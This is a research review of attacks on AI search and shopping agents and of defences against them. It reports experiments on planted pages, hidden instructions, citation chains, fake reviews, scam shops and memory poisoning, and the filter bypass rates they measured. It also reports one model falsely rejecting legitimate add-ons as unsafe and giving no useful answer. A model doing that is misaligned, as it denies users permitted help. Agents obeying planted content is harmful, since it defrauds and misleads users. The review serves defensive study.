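For the main experiment, o4-mini generated harmless requests, each with a bad outcome, guidelines for a misleading page, and a checklist for judging the answer. The team kept a case only if an agent running on Qwen3-8B produced the bad outcome with the planted page and not without it. This left 300 cases, 60 each for advertising, bias, harmful advice, prompt injection and misinformation. The results therefore cover only pages that had already misled a small model, and an average misleading page would probably succeed less often.

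Each agent received five real results plus the planted page. The simplest agent searched once, using the user's own words. The second could choose its own queries, up to three. The third was a deep research agent, which splits a request into several questions and checks whether it needs to search further. The table shows the attack success rate for the five models tested in all three designs:

| Model | One fixed search | Own choice of searches | Deep research |
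|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 90.5% | 77.8% | 57.4% |
| Qwen3-8B | 85.5% | 70.8% | 45.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 81.1% | 65.8% | 44.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 66.8% | 64.8% | 30.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 18.9% | 4.9% | 16.1% |

More searching helped most models, probably because they could compare more sources, but the choice of model mattered even more. Small differences in the table mean little, since another run of GPT-4.1-mini with its own choice of searches gave 67% instead of 78%.

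Reasoning summaries from GPT-5-mini may help explain its better performance. In 178 runs, the summary showed no reflection on the search results, and 151 of those runs ended in the bad outcome. Asking for more reasoning brought no clear improvement.

Misinformation was the most successful type of attack, with an average success rate of 57% across the deep research agents, compared with 11% for prompt injection. The real gap may be wider, because the selection kept only 7% of the draft prompt injection cases, compared with 19% of the draft misinformation cases.

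Dong and colleagues tried two defences on agents with one fixed search. Reminding the agents that some websites might be unreliable had little effect. Having GPT-4.1-mini filter the results before the agent saw them roughly halved the attack's success rate. The filter caught 44.2% of the planted pages, although the researchers had not tried to make these pages hard to spot. GPT-4.1-mini could recognise some bad pages when that was its only task, yet it followed such pages when answering a user. Kawada and Kellis found the same gap between checking an answer and using it.

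### SearchGEO: hidden instructions and false evidence

*How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?* (Chen, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared different kinds of planted pages. Its test, SearchGEO, has 44 questions, 11 each on health, finance, law and consumer software. Each of 13 models answered every question once with clean search results and once under each of six attacks, for a total of 308 cases per model. The planted pages promoted an invented product or service and replaced either the first result or the first three out of ten.

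Two attacks hid text in a page where a person wouldn't see it, either as instructions to the agent or as false facts. A third put the false claim only in the short summary shown in the search results. The other three attacks were openly visible:

- *Forged authority* is one page that appears to come from an institution or expert.
- *Apparent agreement* is three pages of different kinds, such as a review, a forum thread and a news article, that recommend the same product without mentioning each other.
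- *A citation chain* is an authoritative-looking page, a review that cites it, and a forum thread that cites both.

An answer counted as a success for the attacker if it recommended the target, even with a caveat such as "consult a professional". With clean results, none of the 572 answers did so. The table shows attack success rates, and the overall column covers all six attacks:

| Model | Overall | Hidden instructions | Forged authority | Apparent agreement | Citation chain |
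|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 2.3% | 27.3% | 72.7% | 65.9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 25.8% | 2.3% | 25.0% | 45.5% | 75.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21.2% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 52.3% | 50.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 0.0% | 22.7% | 34.1% | 61.4% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 0.0% | 25.0% | 29.5% | 45.5% |
| Qwen3.6 Plus | 14.4% | 0.0% | 13.6% | 29.5% | 40.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.5% | 0.0% | 18.2% | 27.3% | 29.5% |
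| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.1% | 0.0% | 11.4% | 9.1% | 31.8% |
| Grok 4.3 | 7.6% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 29.5% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 7.2% | 0.0% | 9.1% | 2.3% | 29.5% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 6.4% | 0.0% | 6.8% | 9.1% | 22.7% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.3% | 2.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The overall success rate understates the risk from an attacker who can choose the method. Attacks on Gemini 3 Flash succeeded in 31.4% of cases overall, but those using three pages that seemed to agree succeeded in 72.7%. Hidden instructions almost never worked on any model. Hiding false facts in the same places instead raised the success rate on Gemini 3 Flash from 2.3% to 18.2%. This supports Schlichtkrull's argument that an agent that resists instructions can still believe false claims.

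Failed attacks sometimes still influenced the answer. The judge rated, from 0 to 1, how far each answer had moved from a correct reference answer towards the attacker's aim. In 15% of the cases where a citation chain failed to produce a recommendation, the answer scored at least 0.3 higher than the same model's answer to clean results.

The models with low attack success rates seem to have resisted in different ways. Claude Sonnet 4.6 often noted that the planted pages might be coordinated and used the other pages to answer. GPT-5.4-mini averaged only 1.4 searches per case, so it probably relied more on what it already knew. DeepSeek V4 Pro averaged 4.9 searches but did worse than both.

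Besides being tested, GPT-5.4-mini wrote the planted pages and judged the answers, which could have biased the results in its favour. This probably made little difference. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed with GPT-5.4-mini's judgement on every answer in a sample. When Claude rewrote a sample of the planted pages, at most one result for GPT-5.4-mini changed.

### Why copies failed and separate pages worked

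Chen and colleagues then varied the number of planted pages shown to Gemini 3 Flash. Attacks that used apparent agreement succeeded in 39% of cases with one page, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating one forged authority two or three times left the success rate about the same. Placing the planted pages at the top, middle or bottom of the results made no significant difference.

This seems to contradict *Whose Facts Win?*, where a social media account that repeated itself could outweigh a government source, while a second account added little. The content of the extra pages may explain much of the difference. Both accounts in *Whose Facts Win?* posted identical tables, whereas every additional source in SearchGEO had its own wording, format and apparent author. The rise to 77% may therefore come from the new text as much as from the new source.

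The repeated page was also a different type of attack from the separate pages, so the comparison changes both the repetition and the type of attack. A fairer test would show the agent three copies of one forum thread, then three differently worded threads from the same site, then one thread from each of three sites.

The two tests also gave the models different alternatives. In *Whose Facts Win?*, the models had to choose between two equally plausible values for an invented fact, so even weak evidence could decide the choice. In SearchGEO, Gemini 3 Flash could recommend a real product that it knew or had found in the genuine results. SearchGEO also records only whether the agent recommends the target, while the other test measures small changes in probability, so three copies could have made the invented product more attractive without producing a recommendation. With 44 questions, each rate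 has a margin of error of up to about 15 percentage points, so the test could also have missed a modest rise.

Finally, the repetition test in SearchGEO used one commercial model, Gemini, while *Whose Facts Win?* used 13 open models. Gemini may be better at recognising copies. Whatever the explanation, removing duplicate pages is unlikely to stop an attacker who writes three different ones.

### A defence prompt and a ready-made assistant

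The SearchGEO team also gave three models a longer defence prompt. It ranked types of source by reliability, required two or three independent sources for a claim, and told the agent to treat web content as potentially hostile. In a separate test, the same models ran inside OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, with its standard settings slightly adapted for the experiment. The table shows overall attack success rates:

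| Model | No defence | Defence prompt | OpenClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 34.1% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 12.9% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 13.6% |

The prompt helped all three models, but citation chains still succeeded in 68% of cases on Gemini 3 Flash, slightly more than without it. Requiring several independent sources offers little protection if the planted pages look independent.

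OpenClaw made two models safer but raised the success rate of forged authority against Gemini 3 Flash from 27% to 59%. The researchers did not establish which part of OpenClaw caused this. A developer therefore can't assume that a model will be equally safe in a different assistant.

### When caution rejects a real product

Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted every attack in the main test, but it rejected legitimate software in an additional experiment. Users asked which OpenClaw add-on to install for tasks such as managing an inbox or booking travel. With no planted pages in the search results, Claude wrongly dismissed OpenClaw or its add-ons as fabricated or unsafe in 8 of 10 cases, and it gave no useful answer in any of the ten. GPT-5.4-mini gave a sensible answer every time.

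The results reversed when the researchers planted three pages praising an invented add-on. Claude rejected it in all ten cases, while GPT-5.4-mini recommended it in all ten and gave the installation command. Including tests on two other add-on systems, GPT-5.4-mini accepted 17 of 18 invented add-ons, the newer GPT-5.5 accepted 16, and Claude accepted none.

GPT-5.4-mini's 0.8% in the main test therefore poorly predicted its performance on this task. One possible reason is that it knew about established password managers and health treatments but knew little about recent add-ons, so it had to rely on the planted pages.

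Claude's false rejections seem specific to OpenClaw and to risky actions. Claude made none in 11 clean tests with other software. In four harmless versions of the OpenClaw requests, such as summarising flight prices instead of booking a flight, it no longer rejected the product but still usually gave no useful answer. These samples are small, but they show why a test of fake pages also needs legitimate products the model may not know.

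### Invented facts and invented criteria

In *Synthetic Web*, Shah and Ozgur (2026) tested agents on questions that a model couldn't answer from memory. They generated 15,476 articles about invented companies, people and events, and gave the agents a search engine for these articles. In half of the runs, one false article appeared at the top of the first search results. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 65.1% to 18.2%, although it could still find and read the true articles. It did hardly any extra research (6.6 searches and article views per question instead of 6.5), and models remained confident in their wrong answers. A small group of people using the same search tool scored 98% without the false article and 93% with it.

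In SafeSearch, a single planted page succeeded against GPT-5 in only 5% of cases when the model could choose its own searches. The difference from *Synthetic Web* is likely because GPT-5 rejected many of SafeSearch's false claims, which conflicted with what it already knew. The position of the false article is probably not the main reason, since position had little effect in either SafeSearch or SearchGEO. An agent looking up a boutique it knows nothing about is in a situation closer to the one in *Synthetic Web*.

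A planted page can also change how the agent compares products. Luo and colleagues tested pages containing an invented criterion that favoured the attacker's product. In 3,520 simulated research runs, these pages made the product the top choice in 16% to 28% of reports, while prompt injection hardly worked. Telling the agent to verify what it read reduced the attack's success rate but made the reports less useful.

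They also reviewed 34 earlier studies and found none that tracked planted pages from search to final answer in a commercial product. The rates in these experiments are therefore much more useful for comparing models and attacks than for predicting how often a particular product will fail.

### Sales claims and fake reviews

A shopping agent chooses among offers from sellers who all want to influence it. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) describes an earlier experiment, ABxLab, in which changes to prices, ratings, product order and short promotional texts caused large and predictable shifts in agents' choices. Some of these shifts are reasonable, since a cheaper or better-rated product may be the better choice. *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026) gives clearer evidence of weakness. A claim such as "Sold 50k+ units", which a seller can add for free, reduced models' accuracy in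 choosing products by 18.5 to 24.5 percentage points.

Filtering out fake reviews by style may not help much. *Large Language Models as 'Hidden Persuaders'* (2025) reports that neither people nor machines could tell AI-written fake product reviews from real ones.

### Agents on fake shops

*ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on complete fraudulent websites. The researchers rebuilt 363 reported scam sites, including fake shops, investment platforms and rental offers, and added 53 legitimate sites for comparison. The agent started on the site with an ordinary request, such as buying a product, and they recorded whether it completed the payment or handed over the requested data. In a separate test, they asked the agent directly whether the site was a scam.

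| Model | Deceived during the task | Scams recognised when asked | Tasks completed on legitimate sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 11% | 96% | 94% |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 18% | 88% | 100% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 18% | 100% | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | 23% | 99% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 26% | 99% | 96% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 35% | 98% | 100% |

GPT-5.6 Luna's rate is low partly because it failed some tasks. In 10% of cases, it neither completed the final step nor warned the user, usually because of its own limitations. It warned users about as often as Claude Haiku 5.5 did.

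The agents were much more careful with data than with money. They proceeded in 28% of scams that asked for a payment, but in only 2% of those that asked for passwords, card details or access to a cryptocurrency wallet. In 45% of the cases where an agent was deceived, it had noted a specific risk before it acted. Agents often justified going ahead by citing the user's request, treating an instruction to buy something as permission to pay an unexpected fee or send money to a private person.

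When the researchers added a sentence to the request saying that some websites may be scams and that the agent should check before paying, the deception rate fell by 24 percentage points across three models, and from 34% to 2% on payment tasks. The reminder in SafeSearch helped much less, perhaps because its planted pages contained plausible lies, while every scam site in this test showed at least one sign of fraud before the final step. The newer models may also make better use of a warning.

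With the warning sentence added, agents that had completed every task on the legitimate sites failed 5 of 159. If 10 of 1,000 shops were fraudulent, the warning would, at these rates, prevent about three fraudulent payments and stop about 31 legitimate purchases. That may still be worthwhile, since the user can approve a stopped purchase but may never recover a payment to a scammer.

Real scams may be harder to detect than these test sites. For about half of the sites, the saved pages didn't show a decisive sign of fraud, so the researchers added one based on how such scams are known to work. On some of the original sites, the fraud became apparent only after payment. The sites that deceived the most agents looked like ordinary shops, had a plausible web address under their own brand name, and asked for an ordinary payment.

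Fake reviews, trust seals and team pages did not clearly help the scammers. When Wu and colleagues removed them, the deception rate rose by 5 percentage points, but this could be due to chance. Agents may have treated some of these features as warning signs. The features could matter more when an agent is comparing several shops, but in this experiment it had already arrived at one.

An agent has to look beyond an ordinary-looking shop's own pages to find out whether the shop delivers. The researchers explicitly allowed Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8 Flash to consult other websites, including a search engine and services that check websites, but neither model did so in 100 attempts.

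## Building checks into an agent: designs and tests

Because an agent may not check a seller unless told to, its developer can make the check a fixed step. Models pass on far less false content when they receive a correct warning, but an agent has to find that warning first. Other designs limit the damage from a wrong judgement, but they usually block some legitimate tasks too.

### Five steps and one purchase

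Schlichtkrull proposes that agents borrow the procedure of automated fact-checking and add a step for examining the source. Suppose a user wants a refurbished camera, and the agent finds one for £400 at an unfamiliar shop, £20 less than at a well-known retailer. The five steps could look like this:

1. **Choose what to check.** The page may contain twenty claims, and whether the shop delivers matters more than the camera's weight. *VEX-Bench* (2026), a benchmark of AI-written misinformation, scores articles on checkability, potential harm, source credibility, imitation of journalism and the cost of checking. An agent could score claims in a similar way. The base rate of fraud among shops of this kind also enters here.
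2. **Gather evidence.** The agent looks for reviews on other sites, reports of scams and earlier fact-checks. An image search or fingerprint may reveal that the product photo comes from another shop. A valid manifest can show who signed the photo, but an AI detector's flag adds little, because honest shops use generated pictures too.
3. **Examine the source.** The agent finds out who runs the shop and how long the site has existed. If the sites that praise the shop have the same owner, they count as one source.
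4. **Decide.** The agent weighs the evidence, and it needs a set response for cases where evidence is missing or conflicting.
5. **Explain.** The agent tells the user what it found and what it couldn't establish. It should also save the offer, because a later dispute can turn on what the agent saw and accepted, as *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out.

Some warning signs depend on the payment system. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) gives the example of x402, a protocol for automated payments. Buyers using x402 always pay before receiving anything, so a demand for payment in advance is not a warning sign. Under the Universal Commerce Protocol, the buyer authorises a payment before any money moves, so a shop that wants to collect the money before delivery is behaving unusually.

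A search that finds nothing is also easy to misread. *HALLMARK* tested ways to detect made-up academic references. Flagging every reference that was missing from any one database wrongly flagged 73% of the real ones. Flagging only references that were missing from every database cut this to 5%, but missed more of the made-up ones. A tool that also looked for contradictory details caught 82% of the made-up references with a 5% false alarm rate. The camera shop's absence from one review site is therefore only weak evidence against it.

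### What a correct warning achieves

Schlichtkrull tested whether models use fact-checks and source checks once they have them. He drafted 60 scenarios with Claude Opus 4, ten each on charity, finance, healthcare, law, politics and useless products, and edited them by hand. In each, a model acting as a research agent received a misleading document and decided whether to include it in a summary for its user.

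He then repeated the test with a sentence that refuted the document, with a critical description of its source, or with both. The table shows the share of misleading documents that models passed on:

| Model | No help | Fact-check | Source warning | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 73.3% | 43.3% | 11.7% | 0.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 78.3% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
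| GPT-4.1 | 90.0% | 45.0% | 25.0% | 6.7% |
| Command R+ | 98.3% | 76.7% | 38.3% | 31.7% |
| Average of all 19 models | 88.6% | 39.0% | 15.0% | 4.7% |

The models date from 2024 and 2025. Without help, their rates ranged from 61.7% to 98.3%. Fake charities were the hardest case, with an average of 99.5% of their documents getting through. The source warning worked better than the fact-check for all 19 models, perhaps because a refutation leaves the model with two conflicting claims, while a warning also indicates which one to distrust.

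Schlichtkrull wrote the fact-checks and warnings himself, and all of them were correct. The test therefore doesn't show that an agent can find such warnings on its own, and automated fact-checkers still make mistakes.

All 60 documents were misleading, so a model that rejected everything would have got a perfect score. Llama 3.1 8B may have learned to judge sources well, or it may reject anything that somebody criticises. If it does the latter, an attacker could exploit this by publishing false warnings about honest competitors.

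### When a check is worth its cost

An agent that can't check everything needs a rule for when to check. Let p be the chance that an offer is fake, L the loss if the user falls for it, and d the share of fakes that the check catches. The check saves d·p·L on average.

The check costs c in money and time. It also has a false rejection rate f, and each genuine offer that it rejects costs the user B, the value of a good deal. Checking pays if

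d·p·L > c + f·(1 − p)·B

For the camera, suppose that p = 2%, L = £400, d = 80%, f = 5% and B = £20. The check saves £6.40 on average and loses £0.98 in good deals, so it pays if it costs less than about £5.40. The table compares this with two other cases:

| Case | Average saving | Average value of lost deals | Highest worthwhile cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camera for £400 | £6.40 | £0.98 | £5.42 |
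| Same camera, after a first check found nothing wrong | £1.37 | £1.00 | £0.37 |
| Sweater for £60, other values unchanged | £0.96 | £0.98 | Not worthwhile even if free |

A second check is worth much less because the first has already lowered the chance of a fake from 2% to 0.4%. The calculation also assumes that the two checks make mistakes independently, but two searches with the same model probably don't.

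The check on the sweater fails because it would reject too many good deals. The agent can avoid most of that loss by asking the user about a suspicious offer instead of rejecting it. A false alarm then causes a short interruption rather than the loss of the whole £20.

Benchmarks can supply rough values for d and f, but p is harder to estimate. Asking the model how confident it is may not help much. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, tested four models on tasks of up to 50 steps. The models' stated confidence didn't consistently predict success better than a baseline that used only the current step number. Fraud reports for similar shops are probably a better starting point for p, although that test measured confidence in the agent's own work, not in a shop.

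### Warnings that make an agent too careful

The easiest check to add is an extra sentence in the agent's instructions. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured what such a sentence prevents and what drawbacks it has. They wrote 196 false notices, such as payment requests, password requests and schedule changes, and paired each with a legitimate notice from the same invented organisation. Five models rated each notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it and simulated tools for doing so.

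The table shows how often the models acted, without and with a general warning about misinformation:

| Model | False notices | Legitimate notices |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 29% → 7% | 89% → 48% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 72% → 52% | 99% → 92% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 75% → 53% | 96% → 78% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 83% → 79% | 99% → 97% |
| Qwen3 14B | 99% → 97% | 100% → 100% |

For Gemini, the warning prevented 22 harmful actions per 100 false notices but also blocked 41 useful ones per 100 legitimate notices. With the camera's values of £400 and £20, the warning would save money overall only if more than about 8.5% of the notices were false. The warning in the fake-shop tests stopped only about 3% of legitimate purchases. A developer should therefore test a warning on legitimate tasks before adding it to an agent.

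The models also acted on 27% to 99% of the false notices that they had just rated 3 or lower. Without the rating step, harmful actions rose by 15 percentage points on average. A developer could have the program itself block an action after a low rating, instead of relying on the model to follow its own judgement. Kanaan and colleagues didn't test such a block.

After training on 249 false notices paired with refusals and 249 genuine ones paired with the correct actions, two models acted less often on real scams and false claims from archives. The protection was weaker when nobody asked for a rating first.

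*Don't Blindly Trust It* (2026) tested an automatic check on search results that the researchers had randomly corrupted. The check ran each query twice and discarded the results if they differed too much. One model's answers improved by up to 5.9 points, while another's got worse by up to 4.8. The check would probably do little against an attacker, because a planted page would be the same both times.

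### Requiring a second source

False warnings can be as effective as false praise. In *Voluntary Servitude*, Zendel, Levy and colleagues (2026) added fake reviews to pages about tour guides, taxi drivers and other travel services. The reviews accused established companies of endangering customers and recommended an invented company, LocalGems. Models then chose LocalGems for 60.4% of requests, compared with 8.2% when the reviews instead accused those companies of unethical conduct.

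As a defence, the researchers told three models to treat a safety claim as unverified if only a few sources made it, or if the accounts behind it had similar wording, timing or structure. The models could still mention the claim, but had to find independent support before ruling out a company because of it. The attack's success rate fell from 68.4% to 3.6%, and the models still mentioned the alleged danger in 98% of answers.

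The attackers in this test didn't adapt to the rule. SearchGEO's defence prompt also required independent sources, and chains of planted pages that cited each other still got past it. Zendel and colleagues didn't measure how the rule affects genuine warnings. In the sweater case, the bad reviews were about the fraudulent shop, and a strict version of the rule would have kept the agent considering that shop until it found more evidence. For payments, an agent could instead treat an unconfirmed warning as a reason to ask the user.

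### Labels that follow untrusted data

An agent can also limit the harm from a bad page without judging whether the page is true. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) presents FIDES, a system that labels all data as trusted or untrusted and restricts what untrusted data can trigger. The user's request is trusted, while web pages and anything the agent derives even partly from them are untrusted.

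Suppose the user tells the agent to buy the camera if the shop has it in stock for less than £420. The work could proceed as follows:

1. The main model, which plans the task, sees the user's request and asks a tool to open the page.
2. The program stores the page's text under a name such as "page 1" and shows the main model only that name.
3. A second model, which has no tools, reads the text. The program lets it answer only "yes" or "no" to the question about stock and price.
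4. The main model sees the answer and proposes a payment.
5. Before the payment goes out, ordinary software checks the labels against fixed rules. For example, a rule may allow a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted page to influence a purchase, but not let the page choose the payee.

If the page contains an order to send money to a stranger, the main model never sees it, because a separate model that can't make payments reads the page. In a related design, CaMeL, the main model writes the whole plan as a program before any model reads untrusted data. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) explains that a separate interpreter tracks where each value came from and checks the rules before each tool call. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) reports that CaMeL was much more secure than several simpler defences on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks, with a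 comparatively small drop in completed tasks.

Costa and colleagues used the same benchmark with GPT-4o. Against an ordinary agent, 152 prompt injections succeeded. With the rules in force, none did, but the agents also completed fewer legitimate tasks when nobody was attacking them:

| Tasks | Ordinary agent, no rules | Ordinary agent with rules | FIDES with rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work | 75% | 37% | 59% |
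| Travel | 70% | 73% | 41% |
| Banking | 99% | 38% | 53% |
| Slack messages | 93% | 20% | 48% |

Better models reduce this loss in performance. OpenAI's o1 raised FIDES's result on travel tasks from 41% to 68% because it handled the hidden text more skilfully. But the rules themselves cause some failures. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow the instructions in it, such as making a payment, and the rules are meant to prevent this.

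Labels don't stop a plain lie. If the shop's page falsely lists the camera as in stock, the second model accurately reports the page's claim by answering "yes". The label marks the answer as coming from an untrusted page, but the rules still allow a purchase based on it. Stricter rules could forbid this, but then the agent couldn't buy anything based on a shop's own website. As Schlichtkrull notes, the paper that introduced CaMeL excludes attacks with "no consequences on the data flow".

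### Reading pages separately

When an agent reads ten pages together, one planted page can change how the model interprets the other nine. RobustRAG, which Xiang, Wu and colleagues (2024) describe in *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption*, prevents this by having the model answer the question from each page separately. In one version, a program counts how many answers contain each keyword and keeps the common keywords. The model then writes a final answer from them without seeing the pages again.

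In the setting for short factual questions, a keyword is kept if it appears in at least a fifth of the answers, or in at least three answers if that is fewer. If all ten pages yield an answer, a keyword must appear in two of them, so a single planted page can't add a new one to the result. Pages without relevant information don't count toward the total, so if only five pages answer the question, one page is enough to add a keyword. This makes the setting weaker for questions about a small shop that few people have written about.

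The researchers could calculate which answers would stay correct if one page in ten was planted, no matter what it said. About 70% of multiple-choice questions and 26% to 38% of short-answer questions had such answers. In actual attacks, at most 15% of answers matched what the attacker wanted, compared with up to 97% on short factual questions without the defence. With the defence, answers took 1.16 to 3.65 times as long. The models are several years old, so these figures are mainly of historical interest, but the guarantee doesn't depend on guessing the attacker's method.

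The guarantee no longer holds when half of the pages are malicious. Reading each page separately also makes it harder to answer questions that require several pages at once, such as whether a shop and the site praising it belong to the same owner.

### What to store with each remembered fact

Even a small proportion of false facts in an agent's memory can make its answers much less accurate. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, added 360 false records to a collection of chat histories, about 1.2% of the resulting total. One record listed 15 Spotify playlists for a user who had 20. The agent then answered 30% of questions correctly, down from 85%.

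The memory system screened new records before storing them. In a separate test, this screening caught 83% of indirect prompt injections, but it blocked none of the 360 false records because they contained no instructions.

The system also labelled each record with the channel it came from and ranked records from untrusted channels lower. At the standard setting, an extra 0.175 in similarity to the question was enough to offset this penalty. The false records gained 0.32 because they reused the question's words, so the labels hardly helped. A larger penalty raised accuracy from 30% to 48%. But when the correct answers had come through an untrusted channel, the larger penalty pushed all of them out of the results, and accuracy fell from 86% to 4%.

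This is a serious problem for a shopping agent, which gets nearly all its prices and delivery times from the web. Karunanidhi suggests limiting the share of untrusted records among those the agent retrieves, instead of lowering their scores, but hasn't tested this. The poor results he reports are more credible because he was testing his own company's product.

Summaries can erase the origin of a fact, turning "the shop's website claims that it belongs to a trade association" into "the shop belongs to a trade association". *Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes that each claim in memory should have no more authority than the least authoritative source supporting it. Software then compares that authority with the risk of the action. In *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026), the program permanently labels each record with its origin when the agent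 first stores it, and repeated untrusted records can't raise its authority. These rules restrict actions, and the second paper explicitly excludes false records that only bias an answer, such as a recommendation of one camera over another.

A stored fact also needs a date. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Jlassi, Hasan and Chehab, 2026) describes a system that scores each conflicting record by averaging three numbers between 0 and 1, for recency, strength of evidence and the source's past reliability. The recency score halves every 24 hours by default. If two records' overall scores differ by less than 0.05, the system keeps both.

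Suppose the agent stored the camera shop's returns policy a month ago and finds a different version on the same page today. If both versions get 0.75 for evidence and a neutral 0.5 for reliability, the old one scores 0.42 and the new one 0.75, so the new policy replaces the old one. But an unsigned claim from today, with only 0.1 for evidence, would score 0.53 and also replace the old policy. If recency halved once a year instead, the old policy would score 0.73 and the unsigned claim would not replace it. The developer therefore needs different settings for facts that change daily and facts that rarely change.

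On artificial test data, the system wrongly replaced a correct record in 12.7% of its decisions, compared with 23.3% for a system that always kept the newest record. However, it settled only 58% of the conflicts, compared with 97% for the other system. A personal agent can often leave a conflict unresolved because it can look up the current policy again before buying.

*Building Trustworthy AI Agents* argues for storing personal data separately from the AI model and under the user's control. If the user can see that a stored note such as "reliable shop" came from the shop's own website, they can delete it.

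### Asking before paying

A user's approval is the last check before money leaves the account. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (2026) describes an earlier design in which each consequential action needs a new, single-use approval, so an attacker can't get a payment through by planting a note saying the user has already agreed. The paper's own design also gives the program that approves actions all of the user's messages in their original order, because agents often summarise long conversations to save space, and a summary might leave out a condition such as "only if I can return it".

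Costa and colleagues warn that frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue, in which people approve things without reading them. An agent could ask for approval before paying new sellers, but not before harmless steps such as opening a page. The request also needs to include the facts that would change the user's mind. In one test by Wu and colleagues, an agent sent a $150 deposit to a private person, although the rental site stated that the deposit wouldn't count towards the rent. If the agent had asked for approval but mentioned only a "$150 deposit", the user wouldn't have seen the problem.

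If the agent believes a false claim, it will probably repeat the claim when it asks for approval. When it asks to buy the camera, the agent should therefore name the seller, the amount and the return terms, and say that it found no independent evidence of earlier deliveries.

### Products with built-in screening

Some products screen content before a user or agent acts on it. Google's Pixel phones can warn users during a call that resembles a scam, browsers block known phishing sites, and security companies sell filters for text that agents read. A personal agent could use such warnings as evidence, but it would need data on their error rates.

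Google Safe Browsing, which protects users of several browsers, flagged fewer than one in five phishing websites in a study that Wu and colleagues cite. It took 4.5 days on average to detect them. A warning from it is a good reason to stop, but the lack of one is only weak evidence that a shop that opened last week is safe.

Zendel and colleagues tested two filters for prompt injection, one from ProtectAI and the commercial service Lakera Guard. ProtectAI's filter let through 54% of the texts with hidden instructions and all of the fake safety reviews. Lakera Guard let through 16% of the texts with hidden instructions and 78% of the fake reviews, and it wrongly flagged 8% of genuine reviews. Without a filter, the two attacks succeeded about equally often. With Lakera Guard, hidden instructions succeeded 10.6% of the time and fake reviews 47.1%. Two of the researchers have worked for Zenity,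 which also sells security for AI agents.

They also showed one page with fake reviews to four browser agents, 20 times for each kind of attack. The table shows how often each agent recommended the attacker's company:

| Browser agent | Fake safety reviews | Hidden instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Edge with Copilot | 100% | 20% |
| Brave's assistant | 100% | 100% |
| Perplexity's Comet | 60% | 0% |
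| OpenAI's Codex browser | 20% | 0% |

The test used a single page and invented companies, so it can't rank these products reliably. But three of the four resisted instructions much better than false reviews, so a developer who tests an agent only with hidden instructions could greatly overestimate its safety.

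## Assistants in use: audits and reported incidents

Unlike experimenters who plant pages, auditors of commercial assistants don't know which pages from the live web an assistant will find, and they can't see how it ranks them or which ones it filters out. They therefore send it a list of questions, as a user would, and grade the answers. In audits from 2025 and 2026, assistants mostly cited reputable outlets and corrected most state propaganda, but about one in twenty answers on where to buy a brand recommended a risky shop.

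### The outlets that assistants cite

In *Assessing Web Search Credibility and Response Groundedness in Chat Assistants*, Vykopal, Pikuliak and colleagues (2025) took 100 claims that fact-checkers had debunked, 20 each on health, climate change, American politics, the war in Ukraine and local matters. They wrote six prompts for each claim, three as a user who wants to check it and three as a user who believes it. They entered the prompts on the assistants' ordinary websites with web search on, then rated the credibility of the sites the answers cited. They took most ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check and counted government sites and research publications as credible.

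| Assistant | Credible sources | Non-credible sources | Sources per chat | Chats that cited a disinformation site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 86.3% | 0.7% | 6 | 3.5% |
| Qwen Chat | 80.0% | 1.1% | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o | 75.2% | 2.3% | 14 | 14% |
| GPT-5 | 71.4% | 2.0% | 20 | 15% |

Only 2% of GPT-5's sources were non-credible, but it cited about 20 sources per chat, and 15% of its chats included at least one disinformation site. The share of chats is probably the more useful figure for a developer, since one planted page can be enough to mislead an agent. Neither figure separates answers that relied on a disinformation site from answers that cited it to refute it.

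The war in Ukraine was one of the topics the assistants handled worst. They cited about 130 disinformation sources on it, and roughly three-quarters of these had ties to Russian propaganda outlets such as News Pravda. The user's attitude mattered less than the topic. GPT-4o cited non-credible sources slightly more often for users who believed the claim (2.7%) than for users who wanted to check it (1.8%), and the other assistants' rates barely changed.

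GPT-5's result depended heavily on whether its thinking mode was on. With it on, 85.8% of its sources were credible and 0.4% were non-credible, about as good as Perplexity. With it off, the figures were 69.8% and 2.2%. This 16-point gap in credible sources is larger than the gap between the best and worst assistants in the table, so an audit that names the product but not the setting can be misleading.

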